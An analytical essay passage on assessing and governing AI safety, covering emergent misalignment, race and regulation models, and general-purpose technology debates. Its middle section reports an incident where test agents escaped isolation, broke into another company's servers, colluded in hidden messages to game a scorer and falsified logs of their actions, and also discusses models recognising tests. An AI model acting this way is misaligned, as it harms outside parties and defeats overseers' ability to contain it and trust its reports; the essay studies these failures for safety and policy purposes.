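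In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues also got this effect when they trained open models on bad medical advice. Up to 40 per cent of the models' answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. The firm that sells the triage assistant could have the same problem if it tuned its model on careless answers.

Twenty per cent overstates how often such a model would misbehave in ordinary conversation, because Betley's team chose questions that brought the effect out and found lower rates on others. The misbehaviour may also be easy to repair, since OpenAI researchers reported later in 2025 that a few hundred good examples were enough to restore normal behaviour. A bad answer injures nobody until someone acts on it, so the experiments are consistent with the premise that harm arises from interactions. But they also show that an assessor may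 need to know what was in the training data, especially if the fault doesn't appear during the test.

Dangerous capabilities are a harder case for system safety. If a model can find and exploit weaknesses in computers, it has that ability whether it runs in a hospital or on a criminal's laptop. Whether anyone is harmed still depends on safeguards and on who has access. But a developer can decide that the model must be protected from theft without knowing where it will be used. Microbiologists similarly sort pathogens into risk groups, largely by their effects on people, before anyone decides what containment a particular experiment needs.

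People can therefore make at least one useful kind of safety claim without a context, that a model could do grave damage in many settings, so Dobbe is wrong to say that they can make none. A model's capability does vary with the tools and computing time that people give it, so testers have to say what they provided, but they can still learn most of what they need in a laboratory.

### Harm before release

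In July 2026, models from OpenAI did real damage to another company while OpenAI was testing how well they could attack software. OpenAI ran the models as *agents*, meaning that each copy could take actions on a computer over a long period rather than just answer questions. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the incident, reports that the agents got around the controls that separated them from the internet. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers.

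Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's models ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data, though no human had told them to attack the company. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring detected suspicious activity in its own systems on 19 July, and its staff linked that activity to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI says in its technical report that the model behind most of the activity was a research prototype it never intended to release.

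OpenAI also let in investigators from the testing organisation METR and the research group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had intended to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat on it. The investigators had six days on the premises and left much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove confidential details from what they published. The counts are therefore approximate, but nobody disputes that the intrusion happened or where it came from.

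The behaviour had started during training. In May, agents began leaving messages for one another and reached the internet without OpenAI's permission. OpenAI later reviewed one of the training runs that had contributed to the prototype and found that unauthorised communication and probing of the surrounding computer systems had both become more common as the run went on. The training had rewarded some of the probing, which OpenAI says may have made the prototype more inclined to do such things in the July tests.

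People at OpenAI had seen some of this. One team noticed forbidden messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert about a test, and the staff on duty advised that it need not be stopped. In early July the leaders handling a related security problem didn't know how significant the agents' messages were. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported these lapses as a failure to act on several warnings.

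In one respect the incident fits the system-safety argument very well, because several faults had to combine to cause the attack. These included habits from training, isolation software with unknown flaws, monitoring that didn't cover these tests, and staff who didn't pass on what they had seen. The tasks contributed too. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, and these accounted for 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. METR describes many of them as effectively broken, because no solution existed.

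OpenAI's later experiments also support this. When the models ran with the instructions and surrounding software of its public product, their tendency to break into infrastructure during this test could fall more than a hundredfold. OpenAI produced that figure itself, using an evaluation it built after the event, and "could" leaves room for smaller improvements. But the result is direct evidence that the same model can behave very differently depending on the instructions and software around it.

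The system that failed was the developer's own laboratory, with no hospital, deployer or customer involved, which is awkward for some advocates of the argument. Rules that applied only to the use of AI would have required nothing of OpenAI, because it had no product based on the main model and did not intend to make one. A parliament could define running a test as a kind of use, but it would then be regulating what developers do before release, which defenders of use-only rules wanted to avoid.

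The incident also undermines the assumption that the errors reviewers see are honest ones. According to METR, the agents worked hard on ways to falsify the records of their own actions because they believed the scorer would read them. About 7 per cent of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications. This would matter to a hospital that planned to check an AI agent's work by reading its logs.

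All this evidence comes from one company, and the harm was far from catastrophic. One real case is still enough to show that harm can occur before release, though it is much weaker evidence of how often to expect it.

### Safety cases for training

OpenAI's response brought the *safety case*, a method from older industries, into development. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is safe enough to deploy in a particular context. The triage firm's safety case report for the hospital is an example. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) had already proposed that developers of the most advanced systems should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop as well as to deploy. It counted training as part of development and left out firms that build products on other companies'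 models.

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI took up part of this idea in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says that developers of frontier models should have structured safety documentation before they continue any run of reinforcement learning. In this stage, a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good score. OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration. It doubts that anyone can yet make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because models develop unexpected behaviour as they become more capable.

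According to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026) ("OpenAI publishes safety guidelines for AI training"), on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, someone outside the training team would write a dissenting report that looks for flaws in the argument, and the team would have to answer it. Senior reviewers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, would each be able to veto the run. The run would pause automatically if staff failed to respond to a serious alert in time. In June, staff saw an alert and let the test continue, so this last rule would have applied only if the alert had counted as serious and nobody had responded. The dissenting report might have helped more, since its writer would have had a reason to ask what the team had seen in May.

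The proposal is a company's plan for supervising itself, published two months after its own failure, so for now we can say at most that it focuses on the right area. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* (2026) notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning and leave out deployment, both inside the company and to the public. A safety case with the same limits would be of limited use to a hospital, which also needs to know whether the system is safe in use.

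By November OpenAI was describing a longer sequence. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by the company's own employees, and release to the public, with a safety review between stages. During research the company relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it is least sure of the model's behaviour then. Later, when the model has wider access, more depends on its training and on the controls around it. The same model therefore needs different evidence at different stages. A review of a training run covers whether the model could get out of the laboratory. That provides little evidence of what several hundred million strangers will do with the model, which the company has to assess before public release.

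### Tests before release and behaviour in service

The second *International AI Safety Report*, published in February 2026 and chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, found that test results from before release don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in the real world. It also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in tests, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed until after release. The 2025 edition, in a passage that Dobbe quotes, said that assessments often miss hazards and can overestimate or underestimate risks because test conditions differ from the real world.

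The gap between test results and behaviour in use can run in either direction. In the experiment by Bean and colleagues, the models looked better alone than they did with ordinary people. In OpenAI's test, the models behaved much worse than the company would expect them to inside its product, because the testers had removed safeguards to see what the models could do. That was a reasonable way to measure capability, but the results were a poor forecast of behaviour in service, and no standard correction would make them a good one.

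More realistic tests can close part of the gap. A developer can recruit nurses, put them in a busy waiting room and connect the assistant to the same records system the hospital uses. This costs far more than running a list of questions overnight, which is presumably one reason developers do less of it.

A realistic test is less help when a model behaves differently because it is being tested. The July agents spent days trying to satisfy a check that they thought the scorer would make, but OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make it. Their behaviour depended on what they believed about the test. A model that is good at recognising tests might behave well in a very realistic one and differently in the ward, and adding more nurses to the test wouldn't be enough to rule this out. An assessor would want to know whether the model's training had rewarded it for pleasing graders, and the hospital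 would have to keep monitoring the assistant after it went into service. According to The Indian Express's summary of its September guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise that they are being tested.

### How far the claim about analysis holds

The claim about analysis is well established for one purpose, declaring a system safe. Anyone who declares the triage assistant safe needs to know what the model can do, what its training encouraged, what software surrounds it and how nurses behave at two in the morning. Good results on three of these cannot make up for ignorance of the fourth. The invented hospital figures only illustrate the point about use, but the experiment by Bean and colleagues is evidence for it. The evidence that development matters comes from emergent misalignment, which several teams have produced in the laboratory, and from one serious incident.

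Declaring a system dangerous can take much less evidence than declaring it safe. A laboratory test showing that a model can break into well-defended computers is sufficient reason to restrict it, even without a study of its use in hospitals. The claim that nobody can assess safety without studying both development and use is therefore false if taken literally. Someone investigating the July incident could ignore how customers use the system, and a bank that wants to block phishing emails can mostly ignore how the model that wrote them was trained.

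People who rely on the system-safety argument tend to draw the boundary of the system around the place where a product is used. Leveson's own approach gives no reason to stop there, because she includes managers, designers and the conditions under which they work. Extended in that way, the argument covers how a model is trained as well as how a hospital uses it. Applying it to both requires knowledge that no single party has at present. The AI company knows what went into the training but has never seen the emergency department, and the hospital doesn't know what went into the training.

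## The social argument: incentives change what safety work achieves

Even if the AI company and the hospital told each other everything they knew about the triage assistant, they would still have to decide what to do with that knowledge. A company that learns to make its model more reliable can sell the same product at lower risk or a more ambitious product at the old risk. The social argument for the claim about analysis is that nobody can predict what safety work will achieve without knowing how people will respond to it, which depends on what they stand to gain.

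### Critch's three examples

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model* (2024), AI researcher Andrew Critch argues that no technical advance in AI is safe in itself, because its effect depends on who receives it and what they do with it. He wrote the essay for colleagues who want to find a research area that is certain to help humanity, so that they needn't worry about corporate ethics or geopolitics. He thinks no research area, including safety, offers that certainty.

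His first example is obedience. An AI that does what its user intends will also help a user who intends to build an unsafe AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system that could do most intellectual work), for instance by writing the code. His second example is interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, which helps developers understand what they are building. They then build faster, which may intensify a race between them. Finally, an AI that tells the truth will give true answers to someone who asks how to build a dangerous system.

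People can misuse any advance, so examples of misuse don't show whether a particular advance will do more good than harm, which is what somebody choosing between research projects needs to know. The examples also all end in much the same way, with somebody building AGI sooner or less safely. If the main effect is speed, they count against the research only if speed is bad, and Critch doesn't assume that it always is. He notes that a long delay could let spare computing power build up, which a later AGI could then exploit very suddenly.

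Critch is more persuasive about companies. He observes that when someone finds a new way to make an AI do what people want, companies use it almost immediately to release products faster and build better tools for their own programmers. No hospital would buy a triage assistant that ignored its instructions, so a method that makes models follow instructions also makes them easier to sell. He concludes that safety advances almost always bring powerful AI closer, and that it is a mistake to divide research into "safety" work that always protects people and "capabilities" work that always endangers them.

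A researcher who works on making AI obedient could accept all this and continue her work, because she might think an AI nobody controls is far more dangerous than one that obeys the wrong person. Her work would then help on balance, even though dictators and careless companies will use it too. Critch's argument doesn't refute this defence, but the defence depends on estimates of who will control powerful AI and what they will do with it, so she needs a social model as much as he does.

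### Changing the order of inventions

A more systematic reply to Critch is *differential technology development*, the policy of speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that increase it. The essay *Differential technological development* traces the reasoning to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom conjectured that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that technology can provide. Even if that is true, the order in which they obtain them can matter. A city that gets fire engines before petrol stations will have fewer disasters than one that gets the petrol stations first.

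Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues suggest that the approach they describe in *Differential technology development* may be particularly promising for synthetic biology and AI. An earlier working paper with the same title takes low-emission technologies as its precedent. Governments favoured these because they could replace more harmful technologies, and the paper proposes that governments look for other technologies related in this way.

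This reply concedes part of Critch's case, since it judges a technology by how it interacts with other technologies rather than by its label, but it denies that such judgments are hopeless. One way to sort the candidates is to ask whether a company that cared nothing about disasters would still pay for the work. It would certainly pay for obedience, so public money for obedience research mostly speeds up what companies would do anyway. It would be less willing to pay for software that isolates AI agents from the internet during training, because isolation takes time and customers don't see it. Better isolation might have stopped OpenAI's agents from reaching Hugging Face in July 2026, and it is hard to see how it would help anyone launch such an attack.

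An interpretability tool that reveals deception could lead a company to stop a training run, but it could also help the company's engineers fix a fault that had been delaying a product.

Even good safety work can lead developers to take more risk. A laboratory with excellent isolation might decide to train agents it would once have thought too dangerous. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, the AI researcher David Krueger calls a similar problem the "ditch of danger". Nobody wants to deploy a badly aligned system, one that doesn't do what its makers want, because it is useless. As alignment improves, the system becomes very useful before it becomes trustworthy, and during that time the temptation to deploy it is very strong. Krueger imagines a system that would earn its owner a billion dollars and carry a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody. With eight billion people alive, that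 is 8,000 expected deaths, nearly all of them among people who would get none of the money.

### How a safer technology can make a race more dangerous

*Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models this worry mathematically. Two states compete to be the first to deploy a technology that would give one of them a decisive military or political advantage. Each state has a level of knowledge from one to three. In every round, it decides whether to deploy the technology and, if so, how powerful a version, up to the limit of its knowledge. Greater power improves a state's chance of winning, but it also raises the risk of a disaster, which would hit both states.

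A state that waits may learn more. At level three it can deploy the technology with no risk of disaster, but its rival may have won by then. The winner scores 0, the loser scores −*e*, and both score −1 if there is a disaster. Stafford and colleagues call *e* "enmity" and set it between 0 and 1, so both states would rather lose the race than suffer a disaster.

Now suppose researchers make the most powerful version safer. The direct effect is that deploying it becomes less likely to end in disaster. But a state that had been holding back may now think the gamble worthwhile. This is *risk compensation*, the tendency of people to take more risks when each risk gets smaller. A decision to deploy also puts pressure on the other state. Total risk rises if risk compensation outweighs the direct effect.

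Stafford and colleagues plot an example with fairly low enmity (0.3), in which one state starts ahead and a cautious version of the technology carries a 5 per cent risk. The states change their behaviour when the risk of deploying their best version is about 17 per cent and again at about 20 per cent. The right-hand column of this table comes from solving the model arithmetically with the values used for that plot. The paper graphs the pattern but does not print these percentages.

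| Risk each time a state deploys its best version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | Neither deploys while one is behind. If they draw level, both deploy a cautious version. | 4% |
| 18% | The leader deploys a cautious version and the laggard waits. If they draw level, both deploy their best. | 9% |
| 16% | Both deploy their best version from the start. | 17% |
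| 6% | Both deploy their best version from the start. | 6% |

If researchers cut the risk from 25 to 16 per cent, the technology becomes about a third safer, but the race becomes about four times as dangerous. Cutting the risk to 6 per cent would undo most of that damage, but the world would still be slightly worse off than when the technology was too frightening to use. These are the most favourable figures, because when the model has several stable outcomes, Stafford and colleagues use the least dangerous one.

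Once the technology is safe enough that both states already deploy their best version at every stage, they can't become any more reckless, so more safety reliably lowers total risk. Enemies reach this point sooner than friendly rivals do, so a small safety advance is more likely to help when the competitors are enemies. Even so, more enmity never reduces the danger in the model and often increases it.

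The state that is behind can be the more dangerous one. If losing would be very bad for it and its inferior technology has a decent chance of winning, it will gamble with safety. Letting it catch up would then reduce the risk, because it could get the same performance more safely. If the states are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is too weak to have much chance, it waits, and the danger grows when it catches up.

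There is a little evidence that people behave this way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants played a simplified race in which they could choose safe or unsafe development. Those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and players also responded to what their opponents had just done. An experimental game is very different from government decision-making, but the result suggests that position in a race affects caution, and that the effect isn't only due to some people liking risk more than others.

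A model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) shows a similar pattern, according to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared risk of disaster. They race forever when the risk is low, but a high risk rules out an endless race.

Stafford and colleagues found that their main results held under several changes to the model, such as adding more racers or letting a disaster harm only the state that caused it. But the model has an important limitation, which is that its states know exactly how likely a disaster is, and no real government does. A government might think the risk is 5 per cent when it is 25, and a researcher who corrected the mistake would make it more cautious. Safety work that measures a danger can therefore have the opposite effect from safety work that reduces it. Testing AI systems for dangerous abilities is mostly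 measurement, so the results of Stafford and colleagues give little reason to worry about it.

The same ignorance makes the paper's advice hard to follow. Stafford and colleagues don't claim that sharing safety research is generally harmful, but they suggest that scientists should sometimes wait to share a partial safety advance with rival powers until it is good enough to reduce the risk substantially. They also suggest working on the safety of a less powerful version, so that states choose it over a more dangerous one. A scientist with a partial advance can't tell whether it reduces the risk to 16 per cent or to 6, and withholding it may cause deaths. Working on the weaker version seems the better advice because it depends less on guessing where the thresholds are.

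### A developer, a deployer and a minimum standard

Companies that work together also adjust to one another. The firm that sells the triage assistant and the AI company that supplies its model can each pay for safety work or leave it to the other. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) examines what happens when a regulator sets a minimum level of safety for one or both of them.

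In the simplest version of their model, safety is a single number. The developer moves first and raises the product's safety from zero to b₀. The deployer then raises it from b₀ to b₁, the level that customers get. Customers pay more for a safer product, so revenue is r·b₁, of which the developer takes a share δ and the deployer takes the rest. Costs rise with the square of the effort, which means that each further improvement costs more than the last. The constants c₀ and c₁ set how expensive safety is for each party:

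- Developer's gain = δ·r·b₁ − c₀·b₀²
- Deployer's gain = (1 − δ)·r·b₁ − c₁·(b₁ − b₀)²

As an illustration with numbers that don't come from the paper, let r = 2 and c₀ = c₁ = 1, and let the parties split the revenue equally, so that δ = 0.5. The split is fixed here, whereas in the paper the parties bargain over it after the regulator announces the rules. With these values, the developer gains b₁ − b₀² and the deployer gains b₁ − (b₁ − b₀)².

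Without any rules, we can predict what each party will do by starting with the deployer, which moves last. It adds safety until a little more would cost as much as it earns, which happens at 0.5 whatever the developer has done. The developer knows this, so it expects all the safety it provides to reach the customer and bring in revenue, and its best choice is also 0.5. The product ends up with a safety of 1.0, and each party gains 1.0 − 0.25 = 0.75.

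Now suppose a health regulator requires the deployer to reach at least 0.9 and asks nothing of the developer. This rule lowers the product's safety from 1.0 to 0.9. The developer can now do nothing, because the law obliges the deployer to get from 0 to 0.9 alone. The developer's half of the revenue is 0.90 and it has no costs, so its gain rises from 0.75 to 0.90. The deployer pays 0.81 to earn its own 0.90. The remaining 0.09 is better than the nothing it would get by leaving the market, so it complies, but it adds no more safety than the law requires.

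Without the rule, the developer couldn't do this. If it provided nothing, the deployer would add just its usual 0.5, and the developer would gain only 0.50.

| Minimum standard | Developer's safety, b₀ | Final safety, b₁ | Developer's gain | Deployer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 for the deployer | 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.55 for the developer | 0.55 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
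| 0.55 for the developer and 1.15 for the deployer | 0.55 | 1.15 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| 1.15 for the deployer | 0.08 | 1.15 | 1.14 | 0 |

With standards of 0.55 for the developer and 1.15 for the deployer, the product is safer than before and both companies earn more. They need a law to reach this outcome because the deployer moves last. If the developer provided 0.55 because the deployer had promised 1.15, the deployer would do best to stop at 1.05, where it would gain 0.80 instead of 0.79. The developer would then be slightly worse off than if it had never tried, so it doesn't try. The legal minimum makes the deployer's promise believable. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some technology companies ask for regulation.

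In the last row, a strict standard for the deployer alone also produces a safety of 1.15, so in this example regulating both parties doesn't make the product any safer. It does make safety cheaper, because the two companies spend about 0.66 between them, compared with 1.16 when the deployer does nearly everything. Under the deployer-only standard, the deployer also gains nothing, and it would withdraw the product if its costs were any higher.

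### When weak rules backfire

Laufer and colleagues prove that a standard can backfire in any version of this simple game where costs rise with the square of effort and each party gets some of the revenue. There is always a standard for the deployer alone, set below the level the market already provides, that lowers safety. They also prove that a standard at or above the market level can't backfire, since the deployer must at least meet it.

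This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests, because only some weak standards do harm and many have no effect. In the worked case, the harmful standards lie between 0.75 and 1.0. If the regulator required only 0.6, the developer would carry on as before, because that would gain it 0.75, compared with 0.60 for doing nothing. The most damaging standard is just above 0.75, which would cut safety by nearly a quarter. Laufer and colleagues find that the harmful range is wider, and the damage greater, when the developer takes a larger share of the revenue. A small firm that depends on a powerful AI company would therefore be in an especially bad position.

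Letting the parties bargain over the revenue doesn't remove the problem. In the paper's example, r, c₀ and c₁ all equal 1 and the market provides a safety level of 0.5. Laufer and colleagues impose a standard of 0.49 on the deployer and let the parties choose the split that maximises their joint gain. The developer ends up with about 88 per cent of the revenue, its gain nearly doubles, and safety falls to 0.49. The fall is tiny, and the example shows only that a fall is possible. Simulations with three other bargaining rules give the same result. With standards of 0.5 for the developer and 1 for the deployer instead, safety doubles and each party's gain rises by a third.

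In a richer version of the game, the parties invest in performance as well as safety, and customers pay for both. Laufer and colleagues solved it by computer for 49,686 combinations of the two standards and the revenue split. Weak standards backfired here too, when they lay just below the market level and fell mainly on the deployer. The standards that benefited both parties put a roughly equal burden on each. All the combinations used the same costs and prices, so the results describe one hypothetical market and are no evidence of how often real markets behave this way.

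Another example in the paper has one developer and three deployers in different fields. A standard of 1.2 for the deployers alone made the products less safe in two of the fields and lowered total safety across all three. Adding a standard of 0.8 for the developer prevented this and made the least safe product safer than it had been with no rules. The example resembles the case of a general-purpose model used by hospitals, banks and schools, because the developer decides once how much to invest and that decision applies to every deployer.

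### What the backfiring model assumes

The model treats safety as one number, so a unit of safety from the deployer counts the same as a unit from the developer, which is often wrong. A triage firm can write better instructions and add warnings, but it may never find a hidden fault left by the AI's training, however much it spends. If the developer stopped looking for such faults, nobody downstream could make up for it. The model would rate a product with good warnings but no search for hidden faults the same as one that is average on both, so it probably understates the damage that a standard for deployers alone could do.

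The model also assumes perfect enforcement. In the worked case, the developer provides nothing because it is certain that the deployer will obey the law. If the deployer cheated and added only its usual 0.5, the product would have a safety of 0.5, well below the 0.9 that the regulator thought it had secured. But a developer that expected cheating would be less willing to cut its own effort, so poor enforcement could make backfiring either rarer or more harmful, and the model doesn't determine which.

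The most important assumption is that buyers pay for safety. A rule can backfire only because the market already provides some safety that the rule can displace. If buyers in the worked case paid a tenth as much for safety, so that r = 0.2, the market would provide a safety of only 0.1, leaving very little for a rule to displace. The harmful standards would then lie between 0.075 and 0.1.

The assumption is reasonable for hospitals, which pay for accurate triage, but much less so for the hazards that worry people who use "AI safety" in the narrow sense. Hugging Face was not buying anything from OpenAI when OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, and the potential victims of an engineered virus have no contract with the company whose model helped to design it. When the harm is to outsiders, a rule that is too weak is more likely to be useless than to backfire. The usual argument for regulation,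 that companies ignore harm to other people, is then a better reason to put duties on developers than anything in this model.

No one has yet tested for the backfiring effect in real AI companies. An economist could do so by checking whether developers cut safety spending after a government imposed modest duties on the firms that use their models. Until then, the theoretical model is best taken as a warning about a mistake regulators could make, with no estimate of how likely it is.

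### Joint rules without a joint agency

The race model and the backfiring model both support the claim about analysis and extend it beyond what the engineering evidence showed. An assessor who knew everything about the triage assistant, the ward and the training data could still misjudge the effect of a safety measure if she assumed that everyone would behave as before. She would also need to know who competes with whom, who pays, and who can leave the work to somebody else.

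The backfiring model also gives some support to the claim about agendas. The health regulator in the worked case set a standard below existing practice, presumably to catch the worst products without burdening the rest. The decision looked reasonable, but it went wrong because the regulator considered only deployment and didn't ask how the developer would respond. Somebody might have asked if the same meeting had discussed both the developer and the deployer. The race model supports considering safety research together with relations between competitors, because the value of a safety advance depends on how hostile the competitors are, which diplomats know more about than engineers do.

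None of this requires a single agency. The model represents the regulator only as two numbers, which the companies learn before they start work. If an AI agency set 0.55 for the developer and a health regulator set 1.15 for the deployer, the result would be the same as if one body had set both.

The two bodies might not need to coordinate closely. Suppose the AI agency had already set its standard of 0.55, and the health regulator then made its original mistake and asked the deployer for 0.9. The developer would have to provide 0.55 instead of dropping to zero, and the deployer would add 0.5. Safety would be 1.05, so the weak standard would do no harm. If the AI agency had asked for only 0.3, the damage would still occur, because the developer would cut its effort to 0.3 and the deployer would bring the total only to 0.9. The health regulator therefore needs to know roughly how demanding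 the AI agency's standard is, which it can learn by reading it.

The models can't show whether a single agency would choose better numbers than two agencies would, because neither model includes an agency with its own aims, budget or critics.

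## AI as an enabling technology, and where the law places duties

The same AI model can be used in a hospital, a bank and a school, so lawmakers have to decide how much to require of the company that makes it and of the organisations that use it. Many people start by comparing AI to electricity, treating it as an *enabling technology*, one whose effects come mainly through the many other products and activities it makes possible. Economists developed this idea to explain growth, but people in debates about safety use it to argue for opposite policies.

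### What makes a technology general-purpose

Teece (2018), in *Profiting from innovation in the digital economy*, summarises the three marks of a *general-purpose technology* that the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg proposed in 1995:

- Many industries use it.
- It keeps improving.
- It makes it easier for those industries to invent new products and processes.

Electricity, steam power and the internet have all three, but few other technologies do. Teece places hundreds or thousands of enabling technologies below these and calls them "junior GPTs". They keep improving and lead to other inventions, but they need not have a measurable effect on the whole economy. In 2018 he counted AI as an enabling technology that might become a general-purpose one.

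The boundary is unclear even in Teece's own examples. He suggests that the shipping container may be an enabling technology, and cites an estimate that it raised the value of trade among 22 rich countries by 1,240 per cent. But he also notes that the container has hardly improved, and improvement is one of his requirements. *Profiting from enabling technologies?* (Gambardella, Heaton and colleagues, 2021) treats breadth of use as a matter of degree, which is easier to defend.

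Two features of broad technologies matter more for safety than the size of their economic effect. First, their inventors can't foresee how they will be used. The first laser, built around 1960, had no obvious application, but lasers now read prices at supermarket checkouts and guide weapons. An AI developer likewise can't test its model for uses it doesn't foresee. Second, broad technologies tend to fit each use less well. Gambardella and colleagues point out that a laser suited to both industrial drilling and dermatology is usually less finely tuned to dermatology than one made for skin alone. A general AI model may likewise suit triage less well than a model built for it, which would leave work for the hospital and its supplier however careful the developer had been.

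The political scientist Michael Horowitz applied the idea to war in a 2018 article, *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*. He argued that AI is an enabler, like electricity or the combustion engine, rather than a weapon. An army can use it to sort photographs, plan supplies or steer a drone. If he is right, a treaty could not cap the number of AIs as treaties have capped the number of missiles. Diplomats would have to decide which military uses to restrict.

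### Dafoe's three lenses

Allan Dafoe thinks the economists' category captures only part of what AI is. In *AI Governance* (2022), he proposes three "lenses", each of which groups AI with different past inventions.

Viewed as a general-purpose technology, AI belongs with steam engines and electricity. Such technologies make societies richer on the whole but take work and status from some people. They also have military and civilian uses that are hard to separate, which makes arms control especially difficult.

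As an information technology, AI belongs with printing and the telegraph. The first copy of a film or a map is expensive and later copies cost almost nothing, so a few large suppliers tend to take most of the market. Dafoe notes that training a new model often takes orders of magnitude more computing than running one copy of it. But information is also easy to copy and secrets leak, which tends to reduce this concentration.

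The intelligence lens groups AI with things as different as the abacus, the civil service and a king's chief minister. An abacus is a tool that does one narrow job, and only when someone uses it. A chief minister is an agent with his own aims, and a king who depends on him may not know enough to ask the right questions about what the minister is doing. Dafoe considers this lens the least developed and probably the one that reveals AI's most important effects.

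The electricity comparison treats AI only as a general-purpose technology. In an earlier research agenda for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Dafoe observed that people who view AI this way need not focus on AI that behaves like an agent. That is reasonable for a program that sorts photographs, but policies based on the comparison need a separate defence when they apply to AI that does behave like an agent.

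### Opposite conclusions from one premise

Dafoe quotes the writer Kevin Kelly's forecast for the business plans of the next 10,000 start-ups: "Take X and add AI." Little can go wrong if X is a greeting card, but people can die if X is emergency triage. One might conclude that every industry needs its own AI safety work, with specialists to support it, or that AI needs no safety regime at all because the law can apply the rules X already has.

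In *Smart Policies for Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage and Bryson (2016) compared AI with electricity and wanted expertise spread across many government agencies, but they also proposed a federal commission on AI and robotics to coordinate the work. One of their reasons was that the American transport department had needed NASA's help to investigate reports of Toyota cars accelerating unexpectedly, an example of how a regulator can know its industry well but be unable to examine the software in it.

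CeSIA's *Governance Foundations*, a chapter in the French AI safety centre's textbook, goes further and claims that rules for particular sectors cannot adequately handle a technology that affects all of them. The chapter offers little support for this claim, but a hypothetical example illustrates it. Suppose ten industries rely on a model with a hidden fault that appears once in 50,000 uses. Each industry's regulator might see a few strange cases a year and take them for bad luck, while someone who saw the cases from all ten industries would suspect the model.

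Wang, Selbst and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation*, argue for regulating how AI is used. Before ChatGPT, regulators mostly dealt with AI built for one task, such as ranking job applicants or tenants. Those systems made decisions about people, so similar rules on discrimination and explanation suited them all. A general model might help to choose tenants, but it might also write children's stories or computer code. These applications tend to share only technical features, such as how much computing the developer used in training, which are a poor guide to the harm in any one case. Wang and colleagues conclude that rules for general models are often broad but shallow. They would regulate each use and the whole chain of events that leads to harm, including the parts that involve no AI.

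Their argument works for harms that depend on how AI is used, but some harms, such as sexual images of children, don't depend on use. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that the developer's training data and safety training determine whether a model can produce such images, so a rule about the model would be well targeted.

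There is also an economic argument for sparing developers. Teece observes that pioneers of enabling technologies typically keep only a tiny fraction of the value they create. If a company gained little from its model but had to pay for all the harm, it might stop inventing. This is a reason not to make developers liable for everything their customers do, but a much weaker reason not to make them test for dangers that customers cannot find.

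### Normal technology and the fear of concentrated power

Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued that safety is not a property of models. Their broader 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, argues that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will spread over decades because organisations change slowly. They also count electricity as a normal technology, so "normal" doesn't mean minor.

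Narayanan and Kapoor think risks come mainly from deployment, so they approve of regulators who concentrate on use rather than development. They make a substantial exception for transparency. They want developers of high-stakes systems to disclose information, and they support compulsory reporting of harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. They oppose what they call nonproliferation, meaning policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build it. They prefer resilience, which means preparing to limit the damage when something goes wrong, for example by improving email filters against phishing.

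Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had summed up a similar policy two years earlier as "Regulate usage, not development". *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) responds to a proposal for safety standards, and possibly licences, for the most advanced models. Howard argues that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model is a mathematical function and cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something. He would hold people liable for misuse and regulate high-risk applications such as medicine. Anyone who wanted to connect AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose it, and some connections would need safety checks beforehand.

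The two proposals look alike but rest on nearly opposite expectations. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to remain controllable, and they admit that some of their recommendations, such as encouraging companies to release models openly, might make a superintelligent AI harder to control. Howard worries mainly about the case in which AI becomes enormously powerful. Under licensing, a few companies would then have the full models while everybody else got a restricted service, and those companies could become more powerful than any state. He thinks licensing would be a shame but tolerable if AI stays ordinary. Rapid progress towards very powerful AI would therefore weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's case and make Howard's more urgent.

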